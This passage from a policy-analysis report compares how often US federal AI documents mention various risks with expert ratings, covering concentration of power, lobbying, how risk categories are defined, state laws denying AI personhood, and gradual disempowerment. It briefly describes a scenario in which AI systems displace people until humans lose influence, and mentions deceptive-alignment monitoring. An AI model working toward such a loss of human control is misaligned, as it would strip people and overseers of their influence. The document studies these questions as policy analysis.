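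Four of these five risks appear in more federal documents than the median risk, which about 85 documents mention. This is some evidence that documents mention severe risks more often, though false information, with 91 documents, is only just above the median and the count for competitive dynamics is doubtful. The clear exception is concentration of power, which American officials seldom mention. The experts gave it a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. They also put environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, above 10 per cent, and officials seldom mention those risks either.

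Most of the documents are older than these ratings, and legislators may have judged the dangers differently. The comparison can show that officials' attention differs from experts' opinion in 2025, but not that officials knew of a severe risk and ignored it.

#### Lobbying

Companies have a reason to oppose rules about their own power. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) cite the economist George Stigler's argument that firms with a lot at stake have stronger incentives to influence regulation than a public whose interests are spread thinly. This could explain why company policies on market concentration are weak and why some bills fail.

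Lobbying is a weaker explanation for why some bills are never introduced. A member of Congress can introduce a bill without a majority or the industry's consent, and the federal collection includes defunct proposals, yet only 21 documents mention concentration of power. Lobbyists may influence what legislators consider worth proposing, but the counts do not measure that influence. Comparing proposed and enacted texts would be a better test, because lobbying should make enacted texts less likely to mention risks that threaten companies' profits. The MIT dashboards let users filter documents by legislative status, so researchers could begin this comparison now.

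#### The categories themselves

A risk's count also depends on how the researchers defined the risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so a single clause can add to both counts. Franklin's list can undercount, because several of the 11 subcategories with scores near zero are specific remedies, such as "deceptive alignment monitoring" and "macroprudential AI regulation". A law could address part of the underlying danger in another way and still score zero.

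Carvão and colleagues argue that every such framework contains choices about values, which researchers should make visible. Their tool sorts AI policies by five goals, one of which is antitrust. Concentration of power would be much harder to overlook there than in the MIT list, where it shares one of 24 headings with the unfair distribution of benefits. They also warn that scores from commercial language models vary with the model and the prompt, and this warning applies to the MIT mapping too.

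None of these explanations accounts for the whole pattern. Institutional fit is most convincing for the contrast between security and AI welfare, and least convincing for the neglect of concentration of power, which lobbying and the wording of the category more plausibly explain. The study of African policies also found little sustained discussion of structural risks, so the neglect of such risks is not only American.

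### AI welfare and gradual disempowerment

No federal document in the collection mentions the welfare or rights of AI systems. None of the ten kinds of harm in the expert survey applied to AI systems themselves either, so the organisers told participants to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several participants said their ratings reflected uncertainty about this framing more than a judgement of how important the risk was. Hopster would call this problem a conceptual gap.

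Some American states have addressed a related question by denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Their laws list AI alongside animals and features of nature, so the legislators may have been thinking mainly of campaigns to give legal rights to rivers and lakes. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 deals with AI alone and would declare AI systems "nonsentient". The federal count excludes these state texts, which would be hard to classify anyway. A search for "personhood" would count them as attention to AI rights, although their purpose is to deny AI any rights. Legislators used an existing concept, the legal person, which already covers companies, to exclude the new concern.

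The term "gradual disempowerment" is even harder to count. Jan Kulveit and colleagues popularised it in 2025 to describe a future in which AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government until humans have little influence left, without any machine seizing power. The idea resembles the passive loss of control described in the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

Neither survey has a category for the idea that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. The closest MIT category is loss of human agency and autonomy, which 64 federal documents mention, but it also includes a single person's dependence on automated decisions. A rule that an official must approve every automated refusal of a welfare payment could count towards the 64 without addressing the wider loss of influence. Other parts of the idea fall under worse jobs, devaluation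 of human effort, and concentration of power, which are all near the bottom of the table. Adding up the counts would not show whether the idea has reached policy, because a document about unemployment might not discuss who governs. To find out, researchers would have to read the documents and look for the argument itself.
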